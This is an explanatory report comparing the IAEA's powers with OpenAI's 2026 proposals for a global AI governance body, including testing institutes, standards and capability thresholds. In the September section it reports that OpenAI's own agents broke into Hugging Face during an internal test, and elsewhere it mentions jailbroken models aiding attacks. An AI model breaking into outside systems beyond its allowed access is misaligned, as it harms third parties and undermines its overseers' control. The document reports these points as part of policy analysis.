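# The IAEA as a model for a global AI body: OpenAI's May 2026 proposal

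## What did OpenAI propose in May 2026?

On 13 May 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, said it would support a global body to govern artificial intelligence (AI), led by the United States and including China. Chris Lehane, who runs the company's dealings with governments, suggested that the body could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. It publishes safety standards, which most states adopt by choice, and sends inspectors to nuclear sites under binding agreements.

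OpenAI builds frontier models, which are AI models with general capabilities at or near the highest level of their time. Its American rivals include Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Chinese developers were close behind that spring. The US Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the leading Chinese models, was about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). A global body without China would have left out the United States' nearest competitor.

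Bloomberg and the Axios newsletter both called Lehane vice president of global affairs, but he signed a 26 May letter to congressional leaders as "Chief Global Affairs Officer" (Lehane, 2026). Albergotti (2025) had already used that title the previous summer in *OpenAI to open first DC office to push policy goals*.

### The briefing in Washington

Lehane spoke to reporters at OpenAI's Washington offices on a Wednesday, some hours before President Trump's talks with President Xi Jinping. Trump had landed in Beijing earlier that day for the first state visit to China by an American leader in nine years. The fullest account is Maggie Eastland's Bloomberg story, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI governance body with US, China*. Bloomberg Law ran the same story under the same title (2026), with a time stamp of 9:36 p.m. UTC, which was late afternoon in Washington and early Thursday morning in Beijing.

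Asked about the summit, Lehane said that AI "transcends a lot of the prevailing or traditional trade type of issues" and that "there is an opportunity to really start to build something up globally," in which countries "including China" could "potentially participate". These are the only words of his that Eastland quoted directly. They do not mention the IAEA or American leadership, and "potentially participate" is looser than membership.

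Everything else is Eastland's paraphrase. In it, Lehane argued that the United States could use its technological lead to create a global governance mechanism, which would make systems safer and more resilient. He also said that the organisation could resemble the IAEA, and that one way to set it up was to connect an American government testing centre with similar institutes abroad. The phrase "led by the US and including China as a member" comes from Eastland's opening sentence, which summarises what OpenAI would support.

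A paraphrase like this is good evidence of a speaker's general meaning, but not of the exact wording. The second account of Lehane's remarks, in the Axios newsletter of 15 May, has the same two quotations and mentions a global governance system that could include China, but it leaves out the IAEA and does not say who would lead. Eastland is therefore the only source for the comparison Lehane made that day. There is little reason to doubt that he made it, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, named the IAEA as a model in the *Financial Times* seven weeks later, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

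### Linking the testing institutes

The one mechanism Lehane named depends on AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop methods for testing them. Some have dropped "safety" from their names; Britain's is now the AI Security Institute. Their main tool is the evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, which officials and developers use to judge risk. An evaluator might check whether a model can break into a computer network, or whether it keeps refusing a request when a user tries to persuade it to comply.

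The American institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, described it as "created under President Biden and strengthened under President Trump". It works by agreement with the companies. Under agreements it signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, government evaluators can test models before and after release, in classified settings where necessary. Developers may hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*.

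A network of such institutes already existed. The United States hosted its first meeting in November 2024, where delegates jointly evaluated models in several languages and pledged $11 million for research on safeguards against deepfakes and fraud. Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) lists delegates from Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was absent. Connecting CAISI with the institutes at that meeting would therefore have linked only the United States and its partners. Including China would have taken a further step, and Lehane is not reported to have described one.

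The quotations and the paraphrase also don't specify whether the body would be based on a treaty, who would fund it, how members would vote, or whether there would be inspections or penalties. "Led by the US" could mean anything from hosting the secretariat to holding a veto, and the Chinese government would see those two roles very differently. It is also unclear whether companies such as OpenAI would be members of the body, be accountable to it or only supply it with models to test.

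OpenAI appears to have published no text of its own on the body at the time. Its newsletter from about that week, *Intelligence as a Utility*, announced the opening of the Washington office and endorsed two bills, one on children's online safety and one on frontier AI safety in Illinois. The topics at the top of the issue do not include a global body.

OpenAI's closest written proposal had appeared five weeks earlier, on 6 April, as the last item in its *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. The item, "International AI coordination network", describes a global system of AI institutes that would share information about risks, coordinate evaluations and respond to crises. This matches Eastland's report that OpenAI had already suggested in Washington that institutes be linked. The April item does not mention China or the IAEA, and OpenAI described the whole list as early and exploratory. Salvaggio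 (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, read the longer paper behind the list as marketing copy in the form of policy, and pointed out that OpenAI had lobbied against a California bill containing several of the measures it now recommended. That lobbying is a reason to be cautious about how hard the company would push for any one item, though it doesn't affect whether the item is a good idea.

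### Required testing, and the alarm over Mythos

At the same briefing, Lehane raised a second request, addressed only to the US government. OpenAI wanted it to require that government researchers evaluate cutting-edge models, so that testing could take place in a classified setting. This matters because some of the gravest questions about a model, such as how much it would help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, are hard to examine without secret weapons knowledge that a company cannot hold on its own.

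OpenAI gave the details three weeks later in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law dated 2 June. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, the blueprint would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. The evaluators would assess the model's capabilities, how well its safeguards work, and the risk that remains with those safeguards in place. CAISI could then recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision and would have to publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

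OpenAI wanted to make the test compulsory, but the result would not bind anyone. That is a modest power even for a national agency dealing with companies in its own country, and it suggests that OpenAI probably had limited authority in mind for an international one too. The blueprint also calls for cooperation on safety among "democratic nations", a narrower group than the one Lehane had described in May.

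The Trump administration was preparing something even weaker, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity built around voluntary review before release (R&D World, *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*). The president signed it on 2 June, the date on OpenAI's blueprint. Officials also disagreed over who should do the testing. *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report, from the week of Lehane's briefing, of a "knife fight" between Commerce Department officials and national security aides, some of whom wanted a large new evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence. Lehane was proposing to build a global network outward from CAISI while CAISI's own place in Washington was in doubt.

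The background to the proposal was an announcement by Anthropic, a competitor, that its Mythos model posed a potential cyber risk worldwide. Eastland wrote that the announcement had shaken up AI policy in the White House. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* attributed the alarm to the model's ability to find security flaws that had gone unnoticed in software for years. Such a model can help defenders repair flaws or attackers exploit them, and it may find flaws faster than anyone can write and install the repairs. In the same week as the briefing, 32 members of the House of Representatives from both parties raised this concern in a letter to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They asked for wider defensive access to Mythos and to OpenAI's own GPT-5.5-Cyber, and wrote that the lesson was "not limited to cybersecurity or to just one company",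 Axios reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic both met a House committee in April about their advanced cyber models. Members had also attended a briefing on jailbroken models, which are models manipulated into ignoring their safety rules, and had seen how these could help someone carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Some came away with a new sense of urgency about regulation, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). On the morning of Lehane's briefing, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, already described Washington's view of government testing as the enemy of rapid progress in the past tense.

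The mood helps explain why a company executive could raise the subject of China. Before the American delegation left, officials had said they would explore a regular channel for discussing AI with Beijing. A channel for talks is much less than a standing organisation, however, and White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI. The White House did not immediately respond to Eastland's request for comment.

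### How the proposal grew in the retelling

Some outlets soon reported that OpenAI had proposed more than Lehane had. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), published in Pakistan the next day, cited Bloomberg as the source for a "formal multilateral framework". It also listed tasks the body would "reportedly" take on: setting safety benchmarks for advanced models, sharing information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinating policy on high-risk uses. Eastland's report contains neither the list nor a formal framework, though the tasks are plausible for such a body and the information sharing resembles OpenAI's April entry.

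By the end of the month, The Express Tribune had also changed China's standing in the proposal. Its *AI meets geopolitics* (2026), again citing Bloomberg, calls China a "co-equal stakeholder" in a body led by the United States. Bloomberg did not report that China would have equal standing. The change is serious because a Chinese government deciding whether to join would want to know above all whether it would be an equal or a member of someone else's organisation. The only evidence from May on that point is Eastland's wording, which puts the United States in charge.

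### Safety standards or weapons checks?

Fox Business made a smaller change. In Eastland's paraphrase, the IAEA "sets global safety standards for nuclear energy development to prevent weapons proliferation". The Fox version omits "to prevent weapons proliferation".

The missing words matter because the IAEA's safety standards are guidance on preventing accidents and protecting people from radiation, not on stopping the spread of weapons. The agency works against proliferation through safeguards. Under agreements with states, it keeps account of nuclear material, monitors it and inspects the places that hold it to detect any diversion to bombs. A reactor can meet every safety standard while its operators divert plutonium to a weapons programme. The published accounts don't show whether Lehane conflated safety standards with safeguards himself or Eastland did so when compressing his answer.

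The two readings lead to different institutions for AI. A body modelled on the IAEA's safety standards would bring testing institutes together to agree on how to evaluate models and publish the methods, which governments could then choose to adopt. A body modelled on safeguards would need a binding agreement and inspectors with a right of access to data centres and laboratories in both China and the United States to check compliance. Lehane's link between CAISI and its counterparts abroad fits the safety standards, but the phrase about weapons proliferation makes sense only as a reference to safeguards.

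## What does the IAEA do, and which of its rules are binding?

Joining the IAEA does not oblige a state to admit inspectors. A member must pay its share of the budget and act in good faith under the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty of October 1956, but the Statute mostly lists what the agency may do. The main obligations on safety and weapons checks come from other documents that each state can sign or decline, such as a safeguards agreement, a convention on reactor safety, or a contract for a particular project. Article III.D of the Statute also requires the agency to work "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States".

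### Safety standards

Article III.A.6 authorises the agency to set standards for protecting health and reducing danger to life and property. These standards are binding on the agency's own operations and on any operation that uses materials, equipment or information it has supplied. The agency can apply them elsewhere only if the states concerned ask.

Madsen's *Know the IAEA Safety Standards* describes three tiers of standards. The Safety Fundamentals set out the basic objective and principles in language that non-experts can follow. The Safety Requirements list the conditions a plant, hospital or regulator must meet, and the Safety Guides recommend ways of meeting them. Agency staff write the drafts. Five committees of national experts, covering nuclear safety, radiation, waste, transport and emergencies, then review them, and member states send comments. A Commission on Safety Standards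 endorses every text. The Board of Governors, the agency's 35-state executive, approves the Fundamentals and Requirements, while the Director General approves the Guides, according to IAEA training slides.

An IAEA safety requirement can take years to draft and be approved by a vote of 35 governments without binding any of them at home. The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* says that states may adopt it "at their own discretion". But states that receive the agency's technical help must follow its standards in the work it assists.

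Most of the standards' practical force comes from national regulators. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) used them as a benchmark when it revised the principles it uses to assess nuclear sites, as ONR's *The IAEA's International Safety Standards* explains. An operator in Britain who falls short answers to a British inspector under British law, without the IAEA's involvement.

The agency also runs peer reviews. A government can invite a team of foreign specialists to examine a power plant or the regulator that oversees it. The team compares what it finds with the standards, writes recommendations, and often returns a year or two later to see what has changed. Governments don't have to invite a team or follow its recommendations, but many do act on the advice, partly because a bad accident in one country damages the nuclear industry worldwide.

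### What changed after Chernobyl

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government did not announce it until two days later, after monitors in Sweden had detected the fallout. At the time, no general treaty required states to warn their neighbours of a nuclear accident or to run their power plants to any particular level of safety. Governments adopted a convention on early notification within five months, but took eight years to adopt one on nuclear plant safety.

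The *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, adopted in 1994, could take effect only after 22 states had ratified it, including 17 with at least one reactor that had sustained a chain reaction. China ratified it in April 1996, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined* (2008), and the convention took effect that October.

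The Convention on Nuclear Safety made part of the safety system legally binding. Each party must have nuclear safety legislation, a licensing system, and a regulator whose work is separate from the promotion of nuclear power. Each must also report on its plants to the other parties, who read the reports and question one another at a meeting about every three years. These duties are general, and the IAEA's detailed standards remain voluntary. The convention covers only civilian power plants on land, not military reactors, research reactors, or the factories that make or reprocess fuel.

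The convention provides for no inspectors and no penalties. A government that neglects its reactors faces little more than difficult questions from other governments. This is stronger than advisory standards but weaker than inspection, and states would accept nothing stricter even after the Chernobyl accident had contaminated much of Europe.

### Why a safe reactor can still supply a bomb

Any reactor that runs on ordinary uranium fuel makes plutonium, because some of the uranium absorbs neutrons and changes into it. Safety standards cover cooling, radiation, workers and waste, but they don't stop an operator from chemically separating that plutonium from the used fuel. The reactors at Calder Hall in England, which opened in 1956, supplied electricity to the national grid and plutonium for British bombs.

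A country can comply with safeguards and still have a nuclear accident. Japan had accepted the full set of safeguards before 2011, and the agency's inspectors kept track of the fuel at Fukushima Daiichi. Their job was to establish whether anyone had removed nuclear material, which nobody had. Those checks did not protect the plant from the tsunami, which cut off power to the cooling systems and led to three meltdowns.

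The confusion between safeguards and safety has some basis in the Statute. Article XII, headed "Agency safeguards", deals mainly with projects that the agency supplies, and has the same inspectors check those projects for military use and for compliance with health and safety measures. The agreements that govern most inspections today are narrower. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards agreements*, their "exclusive purpose" is to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons or other explosive devices. Inspectors working under these agreements have no authority to order safety improvements.

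### How safeguards become binding

Article III.A.5 of the Statute lets the agency apply safeguards to whatever it has supplied. It can also apply them to a deal between states if the parties ask, or to any of a state's own nuclear activities if that state asks. Under the Statute alone, a country that built its reactors without the agency's help could therefore refuse all inspections.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature in 1968, closed most of that gap by committing states to request safeguards. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which fits only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party undertakes not to acquire nuclear weapons and, under Article III, to accept IAEA safeguards. In exchange, the treaty recognises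 a right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. A state can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

States without nuclear weapons carry out the promise through a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Each state declares what it has, keeps accounts and admits inspectors to check them. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, the aim is to detect in good time the diversion of a "significant quantity", roughly enough to make a bomb, and to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. States with little or no nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends some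 of the duties. The agency narrowed those exemptions in 2005, according to the Arms Control Association.

Of the 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards in 2024, 182 had comprehensive agreements. The other eight were the five weapon states and India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. Those three have "item-specific" agreements, under which the IAEA inspects only the facilities and materials listed. In 2019, according to Hiroshima for Peace, these agreements covered one research reactor in Israel, and seven power reactors and two research reactors in Pakistan.

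A comprehensive agreement legally covers all of a state's nuclear material, but inspectors working under one spend most of their time at places the state has declared. To help them look for undeclared activity, the Board approved a model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts it gives the agency more information, for example on uranium mines and on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, and lets inspectors into more locations. The protocol is optional, but according to the IAEA, a state with a comprehensive agreement that decides to sign must accept every provision. By the end of June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements in force also had a protocol, according to an IAEA report to its General Conference.

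The extra access lets the agency draw broader conclusions. For 75 of the states that had both documents in 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it had not finished checking for undeclared material. A year later the counts were 75 and 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)*, delivered to the Board in June 2026.

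A nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia, still only a proposal in November 2026, shows the limits of access to declared sites. Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at sites the Saudi government had declared, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Short notice makes it harder to hide something at a known plant, but it doesn't help inspectors find an unknown one.

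### What China and the other weapon states have accepted

The NPT does not require the five weapon states to accept safeguards, but all five have done so through voluntary offer agreements. The state offers a list of civilian facilities, the agency selects some of them, and inspectors verify that the material there stays in peaceful use. The state can withdraw material from safeguards on the terms its agreement allows.

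Such inspections can't show that a weapon state has stopped making weapons, and they aren't meant to. Their benefits are more modest. In the United Kingdom, for example, the IAEA has large amounts of plutonium under safeguards, according to its *Legally Bound*. Inspectors can also work more efficiently by checking and sealing nuclear material before a weapon state ships it to a state without weapons.

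China joined the agency on 1 January 1984, according to IAEA records. It signed its safeguards agreement on 20 September 1988, and the agreement took effect on 18 September 1989, according to the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989). China joined the NPT more than two years later, in March 1992. The agreement covers nuclear material in peaceful facilities that China itself designates. In 2004 the Chinese government said it had submitted nine facilities. The agreement does not cover any of China's military programme.

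China's Additional Protocol entered into force on 28 March 2002, the first in any nuclear-weapon state, but under it China only supplies information. Nuclear-weapon states may choose which measures they accept, and their five protocols differ widely from the model and from one another. China's and Russia's give inspectors no physical access to any facility, according to *IAEA Additional Protocol*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation. The British and French protocols generally follow the model, but apply only where an activity has links to a state without nuclear weapons. The American protocol extends to mines and other places without nuclear material, and has an exemption for national security.

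This is probably the most awkward part of the comparison with AI. A global AI body would most need to check laboratories in the United States and China, but both belong to the small group of countries that decide for themselves what nuclear inspectors may see. A body that copied the IAEA's terms exactly would apply its strictest rules to countries that build no frontier models.

### Technical cooperation

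The agency's oldest purpose is to help states use nuclear technology. Under Articles III.A.1 to III.A.4 it can support research, arrange the supply of materials and equipment, spread scientific information and train specialists. In practice it helps states set up radiotherapy for cancer patients, sterilise food or measure soil erosion, for example, and advises them on nuclear power.

Under Article XI, a member requests help with a project and explains its purpose. The Board considers whether the project is feasible, whether the money and safety arrangements are adequate, whether the state could obtain the means elsewhere, and what poorer regions need. If the Board approves, the state signs an agreement promising not to use the help for any military purpose and accepting safeguards on the project. The agency may not attach political conditions that the Statute does not provide for.

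The IAEA has the most control over work that it assists. Its safety standards are binding on that work, its inspectors have a right of access, and if the state breaks the terms and does not correct the breach, the agency can stop the help and take back what it supplied. These powers cover only the assisted work, so they give the agency no control over a country that can develop the technology without help, as the United States and China both can with AI.

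Much of the money for IAEA projects comes from voluntary contributions. AllMind AI, which publishes machine-written summaries and is a weak source for figures, reported that the agency had proposed 452 projects for 2026 and 2027. It also reported that the fund for such work had received €70.6 million, or 72 per cent of its target, by the end of October 2025.

### Who runs the agency

The IAEA had 180 members in November 2025, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). All members meet once a year in the General Conference, where each has one vote. The Conference approves the budget, admits new members and elects part of the Board, but on most policy matters it can only make recommendations. Its 70th session opened in Vienna on 14 September 2026, according to UN News' *IAEA chief underscores commitment to nuclear safety and verification*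 (2026).

The Board of Governors has the real authority. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from each of eight world regions not represented among the ten. There are 13 such seats, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of what AI governance could learn from arms control. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms, using a formula that spreads them across the regions. Wasil and colleagues see this as a way to give the leading powers extra weight without excluding everyone else.

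The United States and China hold continuous seats on the Board because of their nuclear industries, but neither has a veto. Each governor has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, and the budget needs two thirds. In November 2025 the Board voted 19 to 3 for a resolution demanding information from Iran, with Russia and China voting against it. Article IV.C of the IAEA Statute bases the agency on "the sovereign equality of all its members", and the only special role the Statute gives the United States is the clerical one of keeping the ratification documents. An AI body "led by the US" would differ from the IAEA in that respect.

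The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and the agency employs roughly 2,500 people. Members' shares follow the principles the United Nations uses for its own budget, and the United States has long paid the largest share, about a quarter. Late payment is a recurring problem. AllMind AI put overdue contributions at about €135 million in late 2025, enough to endanger the payroll. A member that falls two full years behind loses its vote unless the General Conference decides that the cause was beyond the member's control.

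The Board appoints the Director General for four years, with the Conference's approval. The Director General and staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose industrial secrets they learn at work. Even with these rules, governments can suspect a Director General of bias. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, has held the post since 2019 and was a candidate for UN Secretary-General in late November 2026. Iran had accused him of partisanship, and analysts expected China and Russia to oppose someone they regarded as close to Washington, according to Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN’s top job* (2026).

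### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Under Article XII.C, inspectors who find a breach report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that the state has failed to comply, it calls on the state to fix the breach and reports the failure to all members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. If the state still does nothing, the Board can suspend assistance and ask for the return of materials the state has received. The General Conference can also suspend a persistent offender's membership rights by a two-thirds majority, on the Board's recommendation.

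Iran's case shows how much discretion there is at each step. The agency spent years investigating uranium traces at sites Iran had not declared. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance but did not report the finding to the Security Council. The governments behind the resolution later said in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that they had delayed the report to give Iran more time to change course. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, the United States joined in, and Iran shut inspectors out of the damaged plants. On 9 September 2026, nearly fifteen months after the finding, the Board voted to report it to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*).

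Russia and China had voted against and lost on the Board, but each has a veto in the Security Council. Eight days after the Board's vote, they used their vetoes to block an American draft that would have extended the work of the UN experts monitoring sanctions on Iran. The vote was 11 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). When Grossi addressed the Council on 27 October, he could only urge Iran to let his inspectors in (nuclear-news, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

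The same procedure had more effect in 2006, when the Board first reported Iran to the Security Council. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear work and, when Iran refused, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts both episodes. The agency had the same powers in 2026, but the Council's five permanent members no longer agreed with one another.

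The agency cannot impose fines or economic sanctions. It can demand the return only of material provided through the agency or by another member, so it cannot seize a state's own uranium. Its inspectors cannot force their way into a building. Article XII grants them access "at all times to all places and data", but only for the materials and facilities that an agreement covers, and if a state refuses them entry, they can only report it. Wasil and colleagues conclude that the agency's role is to supply information to the Security Council and member states, which then decide whether to act.

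| Function | Legal force | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Advisory for states; binding on the IAEA's own work and on projects it assists | National regulators, where a state has adopted the standards |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Binding on its parties, in general terms | No one can punish; the other parties review each state's report |
| Comprehensive safeguards agreement | Binding; the NPT obliges states without nuclear weapons to conclude one | IAEA inspectors verify, the Board finds non-compliance, the Security Council can impose sanctions |
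| Voluntary offer agreement | Binding only for what the weapon state offers and the IAEA selects | IAEA inspectors verify; the state can withdraw material on agreed terms |
| Additional Protocol | Optional; binding once in force, with weapon states choosing their own terms | The IAEA, through the state's safeguards agreement |
| Technical cooperation | Binding through the agreement for each project | The IAEA, which can stop its help and take back what it supplied |

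## Which IAEA functions has OpenAI asked for?

OpenAI's first proposal for an AI version of the IAEA would have created an agency with more power than the IAEA has. Three of its founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, made the proposal in *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023). They thought the world would probably eventually need such an agency for superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

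### The 2023 proposal

The authority would cover any project above a set level of capability or of resources such as computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers complied with safety standards. It could also set the level of security around a system and restrict how widely developers deployed it.

The IAEA inspects and audits too, but it can't order a state to delay or shut down a reactor that the state built for itself. That power belongs to the national regulators that license nuclear plants. OpenAI cited the IAEA but described something closer to an international licensing office.

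The founders said the authority should deal only with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and leave other matters, such as what an AI may say, to each country. They opposed licences and audits for models well below the threshold. Those models included everything on the market in 2023, whose risks they judged comparable to those of other internet technologies.

The founders also expected to work toward the agency in stages, with companies first adopting some of its future rules voluntarily and individual countries then putting them into effect. They thought tracking computing power and energy use could help make the scheme workable. They named no member countries. The authority would cover "any effort" above the threshold, including those in China and the United States, but the founders did not explain why either government would agree to that.

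The same text separately suggests that the leading developers might agree to cap how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new organisation backing the agreement. OpenAI returned to a similar idea in November 2026.

### From New Delhi to the Financial Times

In 2025 OpenAI wrote mainly about standards. In March its advice to the White House on a national AI plan described a bargain in which developers would be free to work as they saw fit, but would have to follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" and answer for any failure to do so. In November OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* suggested that the leading developers agree on safety principles and share what they learned about new risks, and compared this to the development of building codes and fire standards. Building codes are a stricter model than they may seem, since an inspector can usually halt work that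 breaks them.

Altman revived the nuclear comparison in February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi. He said the world might need something like the IAEA to coordinate AI internationally and respond rapidly as circumstances changed. This differs considerably from the inspecting authority proposed in 2023. It most closely resembles the IAEA's role under the early notification convention that followed Chernobyl, which is to pass one state's warning of a nuclear accident on to others. In a briefing in May, Lehane added linked testing institutes and a place for China to the proposal.

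OpenAI's federal blueprint of 2 June is much more detailed about the United States than about the rest of the world. Besides the compulsory but non-binding CAISI test, OpenAI wanted large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. These developers would also have to report serious safety incidents, including any unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model and let whoever has them run it). Companies that failed to do these things would face "enforceable consequences".

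Under the blueprint, assessors certified by CAISI would also examine the leading developers periodically. Their first priorities would include models used only within a company, which a test before public release can miss, and progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI development that AI itself accelerates or carries out. These examinations are probably the closest thing to a safeguards inspection that OpenAI asked for in 2026. However, the assessors would be private organisations working under American law, with no authority to inspect a Chinese laboratory.

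In the blueprint's one paragraph on international cooperation, OpenAI urged democratic nations to develop compatible safety rules, trusted channels for information and coordinated responses to serious incidents. It added that the network of AI safety institutes could, over time, help governments "assess whether agreed safeguards are being implemented effectively". That is verification, or checking compliance with an agreement without relying on a party's word, though OpenAI presented it only as a possibility.

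Elsewhere in the blueprint, OpenAI asked the government to tighten export controls on advanced chips and described America's lead in computing power as a "frontier safety strategy". China is the main target of those controls. A US-led body could in principle include China while the United States withheld chips from the country, but membership would then offer China very little, whereas the IAEA offered its members help with nuclear technology.

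Six days after the blueprint, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). They wrote that an international organisation should ultimately help coordinate the leading AI projects to reduce catastrophic risk, and that one of its goals should be to make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed". They did not say whether the organisation could order a slowdown or would only help governments and companies agree on one.

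The essay also shows why a slowdown would be hard for OpenAI. One of the company's three main goals was to build an automated AI researcher, and Altman and Pachocki expected AI systems to be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They argued that people would need AI's help to make AI safe. But an automated researcher could also speed up the development that the new organisation might have to slow.

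In a July *Financial Times* article, Altman grouped the IAEA with aviation safety rules and international financial standards. In both fields, countries agree on common rules and national authorities enforce them. The grouping suggests by then Altman was thinking more of the IAEA's standards than of its inspectors.

### The September standards

OpenAI made its fullest international proposal in September 2026, in three steps over two weeks. On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities, managing risk and keeping humans in control. It also called for governments to set shared "safety bars" for when and how development should slow or stop. Lehane wrote that a developer should put safety first if it could not meet a safety bar without slowing its progress.

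On 21 September the company published OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which asks the United States to lead. Institutes in other countries would help set the standards through CAISI and national industry bodies. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, reported three subjects that the standards could cover:

- how to measure progress relevant to RSI, including how much research AI carries out autonomously inside a company
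- how humans should oversee that research, and which automated processes should trigger an immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, using common levels of severity

The IAEA already has a counterpart to the last of these, a seven-level scale for rating nuclear events, on which Chernobyl and Fukushima both have the top rating. An OpenAI official told Axios that the company wanted its own measures to cover incidents during testing as well as in public use (Curi, 2026, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track*). A break-in in July had given it a reason to include tests. During an internal test, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI cited the incident as a preview of the risks of careless RSI.

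Under the September text, the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and each government would decide whether to put them into its own law. They would therefore not carry the power to restrict deployment that OpenAI had wanted in 2023. The IAEA's safety standards have almost the same legal status.

OpenAI proposed building on institutes in ten countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. It said the standards should not favour particular countries, but the list does not include China, whose president, Xi Jinping, was due at the White House that Thursday.

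Altman briefed the UN Security Council, of which China is a permanent member, on 23 September. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* that Altman asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments, technical experts and the operators of critical infrastructure.

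Altman went beyond the written proposal when he said that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. Such a rule would apply earlier than the 2023 text's limits on deployment. That matters because a model can do harm during training and testing, before its release, as happened in the Hugging Face break-in. But Altman did not ask for a body that could stop companies from breaking the rule.

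### The November thresholds

By late November, OpenAI was asking for limits on model capability. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Pachocki's proposal that the whole industry accept such limits and use perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. OpenAI considers it the closest thing it has to an IQ score for models.

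A week later, on 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is to require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. They suggested that the initial threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

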